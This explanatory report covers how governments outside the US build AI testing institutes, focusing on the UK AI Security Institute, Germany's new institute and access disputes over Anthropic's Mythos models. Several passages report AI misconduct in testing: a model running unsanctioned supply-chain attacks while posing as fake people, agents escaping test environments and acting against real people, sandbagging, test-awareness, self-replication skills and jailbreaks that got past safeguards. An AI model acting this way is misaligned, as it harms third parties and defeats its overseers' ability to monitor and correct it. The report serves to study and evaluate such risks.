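# Building independent AI evaluation and safety capacity outside the United States

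## What does a government need in order to test a frontier model itself?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and draft contracts, whereas older AI systems each did a single job. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is a recent example of a frontier model. Companies build most of these models in the United States and China. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers places that host no frontier developer but still have to govern frontier models. It treats France and Canada as boundary cases because Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose models there, but both fall below the study's threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations in training, which comes from a Californian law.

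Since 2023 a number of governments have set up AI security institutes, state bodies that test advanced AI and research its risks. The first was the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). These institutes do two kinds of work, evaluation and alignment research. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly wider definition that also includes a system's potential impacts. Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and how to check that they do. The two overlap in this checking. For example, a government needs an evaluation to find out whether a model will deceive its operators, but researchers are still developing the methods for it.

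### A test of each kind

UK AISI's recent work includes an example of each sort of evaluation. To measure hacking capability, its staff built a simulated company network called Zero Energy. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the network had passed a security design review and had no deliberately planted way in. The model had to find a route and exploit it without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 attempts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), and the quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. The testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result is therefore much better evidence of what the model can do than of what a member of the public could get the released product to do.

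In a safeguard test, testers leave a model's protections on and try to get past them. They usually look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that overrides the protections across a range of harmful requests. By December 2025 the AI Security Institute had found one in every system it had tested, so the time needed to find one is more informative than whether one exists. For biological misuse, that time rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. This is real progress, but the search still took only several hours, up from minutes, according to the British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

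A test of tendencies measures what a model does when nobody has told it to misbehave. For *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), UK AISI gave the model a cybersecurity exercise in an environment simulated entirely by language models and recorded whether it went out of bounds. (A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people will install.) In some of these simulations, GPT-6 Astra posed as people who did not exist and slipped harmful code into open-source software. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, reported that it ran such attacks in 29.2% of simulations, and UK AISI found a higher rate than in two earlier OpenAI models. The comparison between models is probably more reliable than the percentage, which depends on the scenarios the testers chose and on their decision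 to turn off the filters that normally block such activity.

### Levels of access

How much testers can conclude depends on the access the developer gives them, and this matters most when a model fails a test. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into that network in all twelve attempts, which shows that it can do so, whatever access the testers had. If it had failed all twelve, the reason would have been unclear, because the model might have lacked the skill, refused, needed better prompts, or underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Deeper access helps to rule out these explanations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sets out a scale of access, and most of what follows draws on it.

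The lowest level of access is the public interface, the same product any customer gets. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires at least the ability to query the system, because queries are easy to repeat, work on any kind of model, and show how the system behaves in practice. A government can use public access to test how well the released safeguards hold, but not to measure the model's full capabilities, because refusals hide them. Caps on the number of queries may also leave too few results for sound statistics. This testing can begin only after release, when harm may already be under way.

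Pre-deployment access is permission to test a model before its developer releases it. The developer may also remove safeguards for testers, either by turning off the filters that screen prompts and answers or by supplying a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse. Some developers also show the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Removing safeguards largely rules out refusal as an explanation for failure, and the written reasoning helps testers tell whether a model cannot do a task or is not trying. The Zero Energy and supply-chain tests both ran with safeguards off, and nothing in their published descriptions required deeper access.

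Coverage remains a problem. Testers can try only a small fraction of possible prompts, so the results depend on their skill at prompting. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that queries alone are not enough. Citing this paper, Charnock and colleagues say that such methods have proved unreliable at detecting backdoors, which are hidden behaviours activated by a trigger.

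Fine-tuning, meaning further training on data of the tester's choosing, partly solves this. It can reveal abilities that prompting does not, and it shows what the model might do for someone who had trained away its safeguards. If a model still fails a task after fine-tuning, that is much better evidence of inability than a failure under prompting. However, fine-tuning does not explain why the model behaves as it does, and the fine-tuned model is not quite the one the public will use. Charnock and colleagues place access to the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word or word-fragment at the same level as fine-tuning access. A tester can use these probabilities to estimate how likely a rare answer is without waiting for it to appear. Developers have reason to hesitate about sharing them, because outsiders can use them to work out a model's size and architecture.

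The next level of access gives testers the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its output, and its internal activity while it works. Testers can then tamper with the model directly, which sometimes exposes behaviour that never shows in its answers, or train probes that look for internal signs of honesty or lying. This level matters most for alignment research because it offers some check on a model that behaves well only because it has recognised a test. Apollo Research, an evaluator based in London, raised that concern about the low rates of deception in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. It is still unclear how far the probes can be trusted, so access to the weights gives testers more tools but doesn't guarantee an answer.

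A tester can do this work without a copy of the weights. Under structured access, the weights stay on the developer's servers and the tester works through a controlled interface. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, give every government this level of access, but they are less capable than the best models.

The levels of access described so far concern the model, but some risks lie in how a developer uses it in-house. Only embedded evaluation covers these risks, by giving outsiders employee-like access to a developer's models, staff and documents for an extended period. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at Anthropic. METR, an American non-profit evaluator, found that changing a single setting made the company's systems misclassify traffic from its internal AI agents, which made it much less likely that anyone would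 monitor that traffic. Querying the model would not have revealed this. However, embedded evaluators do not automatically get the other levels of access. When METR and Redwood Research, another American group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident, they could not query the model involved.

How thoroughly a government can test a model also depends on how much time it has. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. UK AISI and Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new methods or rerun failed tests, and often find only the obvious vulnerabilities.

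### Four inputs, and who has them

To test a frontier model itself, a government needs access to the model, skilled people, computing power with secure facilities, and informal contact with developers.

A few American companies control access to frontier models, and they have mostly granted it voluntarily. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot that began in February 2026, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. UK AISI advertises "priority access to top models", but it has no legal power to make a company share one, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. Most governments are in a weaker position than the UK. Schwab and colleagues sampled twenty jurisdictions and found none outside the EU that places a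 binding evaluation duty on model developers.

Skilled people are scarce everywhere and concentrated in a few places. In September 2023, *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gave a non-exhaustive list of six outside organisations that evaluated models for large-scale risks, and only Apollo was not American. Three years later, Charnock and colleagues' study of embedded assessments still refers to a relatively small number of qualified organisations. The UK's AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff, including senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Continental Europe has fewer skilled people to draw on. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025, reissued May 2026) concludes that little of the top AI talent works in Europe.

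The same report puts Europe's share of the world's AI computing infrastructure at 5 per cent. This shortage is probably less of a problem for testing than it sounds, because a tester who works through an interface runs the model on the developer's machines. The cost can be low, as with a $50 break-in. A government needs its own chips to fine-tune a large open-weight model or study its internals, or to do alignment research at any significant scale.

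Secure facilities may be the harder half of this input. In August 2026 UK AISI disclosed 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol during its own tests (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). Some of the agents used their internet access to act against real people. The institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and resumed most work around the start of October, after it had tightened internet access and begun monitoring runs live. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes these changes. Models also escaped from Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Meta's own test environments that summer, so a newcomer has no proven design to copy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a separate heading for secure evaluation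 infrastructure under risk assessment.

Informal contact with developers' staff is the least visible input. Evaluators need some tacit knowledge, which passes through personal contact and is hard to learn from documents. Charnock and colleagues give the examples of how engineers approach security problems and how they understand the weaknesses of existing systems. They add that employees may tell a reviewer things in conversation that they would not put through a formal channel. Most of these conversations happen in and around the developers' offices in the San Francisco Bay Area. METR and Redwood Research, which have both worked inside a developer, are also based there, in Berkeley. The main exception among developers is Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London and a research agreement with UK AISI.

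### Independent of whom?

People who call for independent testing capacity tend to conflate three aims that need different policies. The first is independence from developers, so that a company cannot decide what a tester examines or publishes. The second is independence from the United States government, so that it cannot end the testing. The third is building a domestic frontier model.

Events in autumn 2026 showed that an evaluator can have one of the first two without the other. UK AISI is part of a British ministry, and no AI company employs its staff. Yet in September, Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) covered reports that both companies might keep new models from it. In October, The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a newspaper report that the Trump administration had asked developers not to share unreleased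 models with the institute, but had since dropped the request. An evaluator whose staff and budget are independent of the companies can thus still lose access to their models because of a request from a foreign government.

This section is about independence from developers and from Washington. Building a rival model is a separate industrial project, and succeeding at it would not guarantee either kind of independence. Negele and colleagues estimate that European companies are 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. A French or Canadian frontier model would give its home government something to test, if the company agreed or the law required it. That government would still have to find out what GPT-6.2 Astra can do, and it would also need testers who were independent of the domestic developer.

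## How did Britain build its institute, and can other countries copy it?

UK AISI's origins go back to a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Sunak recalled that the pace of development had surprised even the three executives. By June the government had set up a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million, and Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, had agreed to chair it. Ministers modelled it on the Covid-19 Vaccine Taskforce, and Hogarth reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, according to the government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*.

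The taskforce started with almost no expertise. It sat in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had roughly 1,500 civil servants and, when Hogarth arrived, one frontier AI researcher, who had paused a PhD to take the job. Eleven weeks later the team had more than 50 years of combined frontier experience and included people from DeepMind, Microsoft and Redwood Research. Hogarth gave these figures in the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), as the body was renamed that September. Headcounts are a more informative measure of a small team, because one senior hire can add a decade to its total experience. The team had 23 technical researchers in February 2024 (Hogarth, 2024, *AI Safety Institute*) and more than 30 that May (AI Security Institute, *Fourth progress report*). It now has over 100.

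Sunak announced a permanent AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park. It became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. By then Labour had replaced Sunak's Conservatives in government, and the institute has since outlasted a second prime minister, Keir Starmer. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) describes how the Trump administration renamed the institute's American counterpart in 2025 and gave it a mission more focused on innovation and American competitiveness. The British institute kept its budget and continued to grow after its own name change.

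### Money, pay and hiring

The AI Security Institute says it receives £66 million per financial year. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026), a legal report on the German plans, gives the same figure. DSIT's annual report (2026) allocates £240 million to the institute within a four-year research budget that began in 2026–27, an average of £60 million a year. *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* (Ingham, 2026) reports that a Budget package in October 2026 included £120 million for the institute. More money is coming, but how much the annual figure rises depends on how many years the package covers and whether it includes money already promised.

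The institute also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing, including the national supercomputing programme. This is on top of its £66 million cash budget, so a country that matched only the cash would have fewer resources.

Pay was harder to arrange. AI companies offer far more than a government department can, and the Frontier AI Taskforce's second progress report describes persuading leading researchers to join as its hardest challenge so far. According to Farrell (2026), *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, the institute narrowed the gap by offering technical experts double the regular civil service salary and counting the cost as research and development, under capital expenditure. British departments have separate budgets for investment and day-to-day running costs, and salaries normally fall under running costs. Farrell is an outside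 policy analyst, and the official accounts of the institute's hiring don't mention this budget treatment, so it would be worth confirming before another finance ministry copies it. Even with the higher salaries, the institute pays less than industry. A 2026 advertisement for its top job, the AI Security Institute's *Director AISI*, offered £100,000 to £162,500.

Hiring rules were another obstacle. British law normally requires civil servants to be hired through fair and open competition, which takes time. Candidates for frontier AI jobs are used to going from application to first day in about a week, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The commission regulates civil service recruitment and can exempt appointments when the needs of the service justify it. After the institute approached it in 2024,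 the two developed Class Approvals, which let the institute hire a limited number of people for certain types of role without an open competition. In return, the institute must put candidates through several technical and behavioural interviews and report on how it uses the exemption. The commission publishes the more senior exceptions. It raised the limit once it was satisfied with the reporting, and has since offered the scheme to other public bodies.

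The AI Security Institute can also recruit from abroad. In its job advertisements, it encourages people to apply even if they do not meet the civil service's standard nationality requirements. It says it "may be able to" hire people of any nationality, so such hires are at its discretion.

The institute is based in London, close to ministers and Google DeepMind, and in 2024 it announced a second office in San Francisco. Its access to models depends on voluntary agreements. Hogarth's first report says Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had already promised the taskforce deep access to their models, and DSIT's latest annual report says the institute now has access agreements with the major frontier developers.

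### Which of these made the difference?

The people who built the institute mostly credit its recruitment. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer until September 2026, said the hiring process it devised with the commission let it compete for sought-after specialists. Hogarth put more emphasis on the mission, writing that the first researchers came because public service offered a chance to change how society deals with AI risk. He also thanked the prime minister for releasing Ollie Ilott, a senior Downing Street official, to run the taskforce.

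Outside observers give overlapping explanations of how Britain built its institute. Farrell cites pay, quick hiring and the technical staff's closeness to the prime minister. Grimm, in *Getting frontier access*, a commentary on European policy, also cites pay, along with mission focus and fast, flexible hiring, including of foreigners. Pralle and colleagues add computing, an attractive location and a scientific mandate separate from regulation. *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026), a position paper from Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, puts the reputation of the technical leadership first because well-known researchers attract others, and says Sunak personally helped recruit the first of them.

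All of this evidence comes from people who were involved or were arguing for a policy. Britain built only one institute and made these changes together, so nobody can say with confidence what would have happened without the higher pay, for example. The order of events helps a little. The commission dates the approach that led to Class Approvals to 2024, and the institute already had 23 technical researchers by early February of that year. The scheme therefore can't explain the founding team, although it probably helped the institute grow from about 30 researchers to more than 100. The prime minister's backing, the pay and the novelty of the job are more plausible explanations for the founding team.

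AI companies first promised the British prime minister access in 2023, when he was about to host a world summit on AI and the taskforce had hardly any researchers and no record of testing. Bitkom says the institute's research leads developers to give it access voluntarily, because they benefit from its competence. That may well explain why they have continued, but it is unlikely to explain their first promise. A country that starts in 2026 can hire good researchers but would still lack Britain's advantage of being the first government to ask.

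London's existing AI industry probably also helped. Geoffrey Irving, now the institute's chief scientist, joined from Google DeepMind, where he had led an alignment team. A government without a frontier developer in its capital would have to persuade more senior hires to move from abroad.

Relying on a few people also has a drawback. In September 2026 Leung stepped back from full-time work for personal reasons and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She had been the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, so her stepping back removed much of the direct link to Downing Street that Farrell admired.

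### What the institute has produced

Of the institute's work, its test of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, attracted the most attention abroad. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, and the institute published its results within six days. Two days after that, ministers wrote to British businesses about the threat (Kendall and Jarvis, *AI cyber threats*, 2026). The testing may have taken longer than six days, since a minister told the House of Lords in June that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Mythos before its release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

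The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag exercises, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at the expert level, where no model had completed any task before April 2025. Real attacks chain together many skills that these exercises test one at a time, so the institute had also built The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture. It estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

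The test network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once somebody had given it network access, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. Mythos Preview failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial control systems. But it got stuck in the ordinary office computing part, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

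A newer version of the model exceeded those limits when the institute tested it in May. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that it took over The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones could partly be luck, but solving Cooling Tower for the first time is firmer evidence of improvement. This shows the practical value of a standing team with its tests already built. A team that had begun designing a network in April would have published its first result after the model had changed.

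The institute's record on vulnerabilities is harder to assess. AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in March 2026 that its testing had found "a large number" of weaknesses in models, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic fixed before release (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the number at dozens. Neither source lists the weaknesses, and there are good reasons not to publish instructions for defeating a product's safeguards, but outsiders cannot tell how serious the weaknesses were or whether the companies would have found them anyway. There is a firmer figure for the amount of testing, as DSIT says the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models.

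The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* contains trends that only an organisation testing over several years could have measured. For example, success rates on its tests of self-replication skills, which a model would need to copy itself to other machines, rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

Inspect, which may be the institute's most widely used product, is software for building and running evaluations. The institute released it as open source in 2024. Without something like it, every new team has to write its own code to give models tasks, record what they do and score the results. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that several other national institutes and independent evaluators in the United States and elsewhere use Inspect. It is the easy part of Britain's work to copy, since anyone can download it, and sharing it makes results from different institutes easier to compare.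 A country that adopts it still needs secret test questions, simulated networks and people who know how to interpret a strange result.

The institute also funds outside research. It supports the Alignment Project, a consortium that is distributing up to £27 million for alignment research.

Wählisch raises a more basic doubt about the British approach. The institute can discover that a model is dangerous, but it cannot make the developer strengthen the safeguards or delay the release. It also has a reason to soften its public criticism, because it needs the company's cooperation for future tests. Companies can mention government testing in their documents without disclosing what the testers found. Wählisch suggests judging an institute by whether anyone acts on its findings. The fixes Narayan described and the letter to businesses would both count, but the government holds much of the evidence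 for the fixes.

British MPs have also had trouble overseeing it. In September 2026 the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that its request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

### Germany decides to follow

Germany endorsed the idea of such institutes at the Seoul summit in May 2024 but did not decide to establish one until 8 June 2026, when its National Security Council, which the chancellor chairs, approved an AI Safety and Security Institute (DE-AISI). Wählisch links the wider public interest to a German debate about whether attackers could use Claude Mythos against the country's financial system. Digital minister Karsten Wildberger said the government was modelling the institute on the British one and wanted world-leading experts who could test new models quickly, according to dpa's *Germany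 to set up national AI safety institute*.

The initial tasks of Germany's institute are to analyse what advanced models can do and what risks they bring, work with similar bodies abroad, and develop common standards with them. Its immediate goal is to assess the models' effects on German cybersecurity, according to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenlights an AI Safety Institute*. Pralle and colleagues give two reasons Germany would want its own institute even though the European Commission's AI Office already supervises general-purpose models. National security remains the responsibility of each member state, and the EU's rules define systemic risk by its effect on the European market rather than by any one country's exposure.

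The German government made the institute "virtual" so that it could start quickly. It is not yet a legal entity and uses existing staff at two agencies, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) for security and the Federal Network Agency (BNetzA) for safety. By early August, a ministry spokesperson said that this core team was working and already talking to its British and French counterparts. On 31 August, the government formally announced the institute and chose Berlin as its seat. The digital and interior ministries set it up jointly, according to Invest in Berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026).

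This approach got the institute going within about three months of the decision, whereas Hogarth's taskforce in Britain spent its first three months recruiting researchers from AI companies and safety organisations. An initial group of officials from a cybersecurity agency and a network regulator can gather information and make contacts, but it is not yet the team of world-class experts that Wildberger described.

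The German institute will be in Berlin for its first phase, but its location after that is undecided. The Saarland and Bavaria both campaigned for it, and the Saarland's premier offered to help with the rent. German governments have long spread federal institutions around the country, so the contest will probably resume when the institute expands. Pralle and colleagues favour Berlin for the second phase too, because the institute's main job is to advise ministries, sometimes at short notice and on classified matters. They point out that Germany moved its foreign intelligence service to the capital for a similar reason. Britain's experience partly supports them, although London is also close to a frontier developer and Berlin is not.

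The institute's scope is also unsettled. Bitkom wants it to study only the largest threats to national security and sovereignty, such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, mass manipulation and loss of control over AI systems. CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?* lists the researchers behind a rival concept, who come from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, the CISPA cybersecurity centre, Oxford and Freiburg. According to Wählisch, researchers at the German Research Center want the institute to cover privacy, ethics and the use of AI in areas such as employment and healthcare. These subjects are important, but they require different staff from those who break into simulated networks. If the budget resembles Britain's, the narrow version looks more likely to produce tests that developers take seriously.

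### The case for a state-owned company

The most technical open question is the institute's legal form. In July 2026 the German government told parliament that it could not yet give details. The leading proposal is a limited liability company (GmbH) owned entirely by the federal government. Bitkom backs it, as do Pralle and colleagues, who set out the legal case. KIRA, a German centre that studies AI risks, also backs it and described the idea in *AI Security Institute* (2025), its March 2025 entry in the parliamentary lobbying register.

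The argument starts with Germany's *Besserstellungsverbot* (ban on better treatment), which prohibits bodies that depend on federal money from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees earn. This would rule out anything like the doubled salaries that Farrell describes in Britain.

Becoming a company solves only part of the problem. A GmbH operates under private law, so public-sector wage agreements do not bind it in the way they bind a federal authority. But the ban on better treatment would still apply to a company that the federal government funds, so the institute would also need an exemption.

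Germany's Federal Agency for Disruptive Innovation, SPRIND, is a precedent for setting pay flexibly. It is a federally owned limited company (GmbH) that funds high-risk inventions. Section 5 of the SPRIND Act, which parliament passed in 2023, lets the company decide for itself to pay above the usual level when there are compelling reasons. Legislators reasoned that an employer in a very competitive field has to be able to negotiate quickly and make a binding offer. Without such a provision, a candidate with an offer from Anthropic might have to wait while a ministry considered the request.

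The second advantage is that the institute could keep some unspent money for later years. Public funds normally have to be used within the financial year, which encourages a young organisation to spend in December on whatever it can get. This is a poor fit for a testing institute, whose needs depend on when companies finish new models and when good candidates become available. Germany's Federal Budget Code allows parliament to place some funds under *Selbstbewirtschaftung* (self-administration), which lets the recipient carry them into later years and move them between approved purposes. The SPRIND Act does this for 30% of the company's annual federal allocation. If DE-AISI had the same share and the €75 million a year that Bitkom proposes, it could carry over up to €22.5 million.

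Pralle and colleagues argue that a company would remain under democratic control because the government, as the only shareholder, would appoint the executive director, could give instructions and would have extensive rights to information. These powers would help keep the company accountable, but they could also weaken its scientific independence. A ministry that can instruct the director could discourage an inconvenient publication, unless the company's founding documents prevent it. Wählisch recommends that the institute have stable funding and the freedom to publish unwelcome findings, whatever its legal form.

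The legal form may matter less than this debate suggests. Pralle and colleagues acknowledge that the benefits of a GmbH depend on the law that parliament passes with it. Whether a public authority could get the same freedoms is an open question, but the British case suggests that it is possible in principle. UK AISI is an ordinary part of a ministry and, according to Hogarth's first report, follows the same Treasury spending controls as the rest of the department. It got its flexibility through exceptions within the system. German administrative law may leave less room for such exceptions, in which case a company would be more practical. A cabinet decision alone could found the GmbH, according to Bitkom, but the pay exemption needs legislation. A government in a hurry could easily create the company first and leave the exemption, which is the main reason for choosing a GmbH, for later.

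Bitkom asks for at least €100 million over the first two years and at least €75 million a year after that, which is roughly the British level. It would release the money in stages, as the institute hires top people. This is a sensible safeguard against building an expensive organisation that cannot do the work, but it could backfire if candidates want secure funding before they sign.

### Why regulators make awkward hosts

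The two agencies that host the German nucleus can both enforce rules, which may discourage companies from letting it test their models. BNetzA is the central authority for enforcing the EU AI Act in Germany, and BSI has enforcement powers in information security.

Suppose a developer voluntarily shows DE-AISI an unreleased model, and the testers find that its safeguards are weak. If the testers work within BNetzA, the developer may fear that the agency will use what they learned to ask the European Commission to act against the company under the AI Act. A cautious lawyer would advise the company to share less or wait until release, and the institute would lose the early access it needs. Pralle and colleagues describe this risk and suggest that DE-AISI give the two agencies only general findings about frontier AI, not confidential information about a particular developer. BSI has publicly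 described the institute as non-regulatory, which should help.

This argument is plausible, but it rests on assumptions about how developers would reason, not on a recorded refusal. Some of its supporters also have an interest in the outcome. Bitkom's members include nearly all the large global technology companies, which unsurprisingly prefer a tester without powers. Separation from regulators doesn't guarantee access either. UK AISI has no regulatory role, but it lost early access to new models for 17 days in autumn 2026 because of a White House request.

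Under a strict separation, testers who found something serious could not tell the regulator which company was responsible, so nothing might be done about it. Wählisch wants Germany to decide in advance which authority can demand corrective action, and when the institute must involve BSI, BNetzA or the AI Office. The two positions conflict, but a compromise seems possible. The institute could keep ordinary results confidential and publish a short list of emergencies in which it will inform a regulator. Developers would then know the terms before they shared anything, though some would probably still share less than they would with an institute that kept everything confidential.

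### Institutes elsewhere

Germany is joining a group of countries that already have an institute. Bitkom's paper lists nine as of June 2026, including Canada, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia. Wählisch's list, from September, includes India, which Bitkom's does not. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that countries often set up these bodies with British help. The institutes differ a good deal in structure, so it is hard to tell from the name whether one can test a frontier model. In the table, "not checked" marks details that may well be public.

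| Country | Founded | Host | Budget | Staff | Power to compel developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2023 | DSIT, a ministry | £66 million a year | Over 100 technical; over 250 in total, according to Bitkom | None |
| Germany | Decided June 2026 | BSI and BNetzA for now | Proposals range from €60 million to at least €75 million a year | Not checked | None planned |
| France | By June 2026; exact date not checked | Four existing bodies | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
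| Japan | By June 2026; exact date not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| South Korea | By June 2026; exact date not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Singapore | By June 2026; exact date not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Canada | By June 2026; exact date not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
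| Australia | By June 2026; exact date not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| India | By September 2026; exact date not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security is the closest comparison to Germany's first phase. It brings together four organisations with expertise in cybersecurity, digital research, technical testing and regulation, without being a separate legal entity. With this arrangement, a government does not have to start from nothing or duplicate other agencies' work. However, each member presumably keeps its own pay scales and hiring rules, the kind of constraints Britain had to work around. The institute also includes regulatory expertise, so if developers still give it early access to their models, Germany will have less reason to fear that BNetzA's involvement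 will keep them away.

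## Who decides which governments may test American models?

Formally, the companies decide which governments may test their models, but during 2026 the US government took a growing part in these decisions. Most of the disputes concerned Anthropic's Claude Mythos models. UK AISI tested the first of them in April, but the European Union's agencies could not test any until September.

### The closed list of April and May

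On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. Under Project Glasswing, it gave access to a small group of organisations, mostly large American companies, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers had anything comparable. By the end of the month about 50 organisations, including the US National Security Agency, had access, and Anthropic wanted to add roughly 70 more.

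The White House objected to Anthropic's plan to give more companies access to Mythos. The public account comes from the Wall Street Journal and an unnamed official who spoke to Bloomberg, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. One reported reason was security. The other was that officials believed Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Anthropic disputed the second reason on the record, saying in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) that compute "is not a constraint".

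The European Commission, the EU's executive, was asking for access too. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said on 11 May that it had been trying for weeks and had met Anthropic four or five times, without success. Schaefer (2026), in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, quotes Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher, who suggested that Anthropic wanted only the best outside testers, with little risk of leaks and little bureaucracy, and that UK AISI had a track record while the Commission's AI Office was unproven. This is plausible but can't be the full explanation, because OpenAI was sharing its cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, with the same AI Office that month.

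At the end of May, Commission officials arranged to visit Anthropic in San Francisco. An unnamed person told Bloomberg that any final decision would probably need the US government's approval, according to the Miami Herald's *EU braces for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model*. Quartz (2026), citing CNBC, reports that Anthropic similarly held that it needed clearance from Washington before giving foreign governments access. The British government had been testing Mythos since April, so either Washington had already cleared that access or the requirement was new.

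### An offer in June, then a ban

On 1 June, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported, also citing unnamed people, that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would join Project Glasswing. The Commission confirmed only that it had held productive meetings about possible future access, according to Reuters' *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic over possible future access* (2026).

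On 9 June, Anthropic released a new model in two versions: Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was available to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that UK AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch.

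The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got around those safeguards. They prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic says it then gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its older and weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them succeeded. If so, the ban did little to keep a new capability from foreign users. Anthropic had an interest in showing this. It also says the government's letter contained no specific details of the concern.

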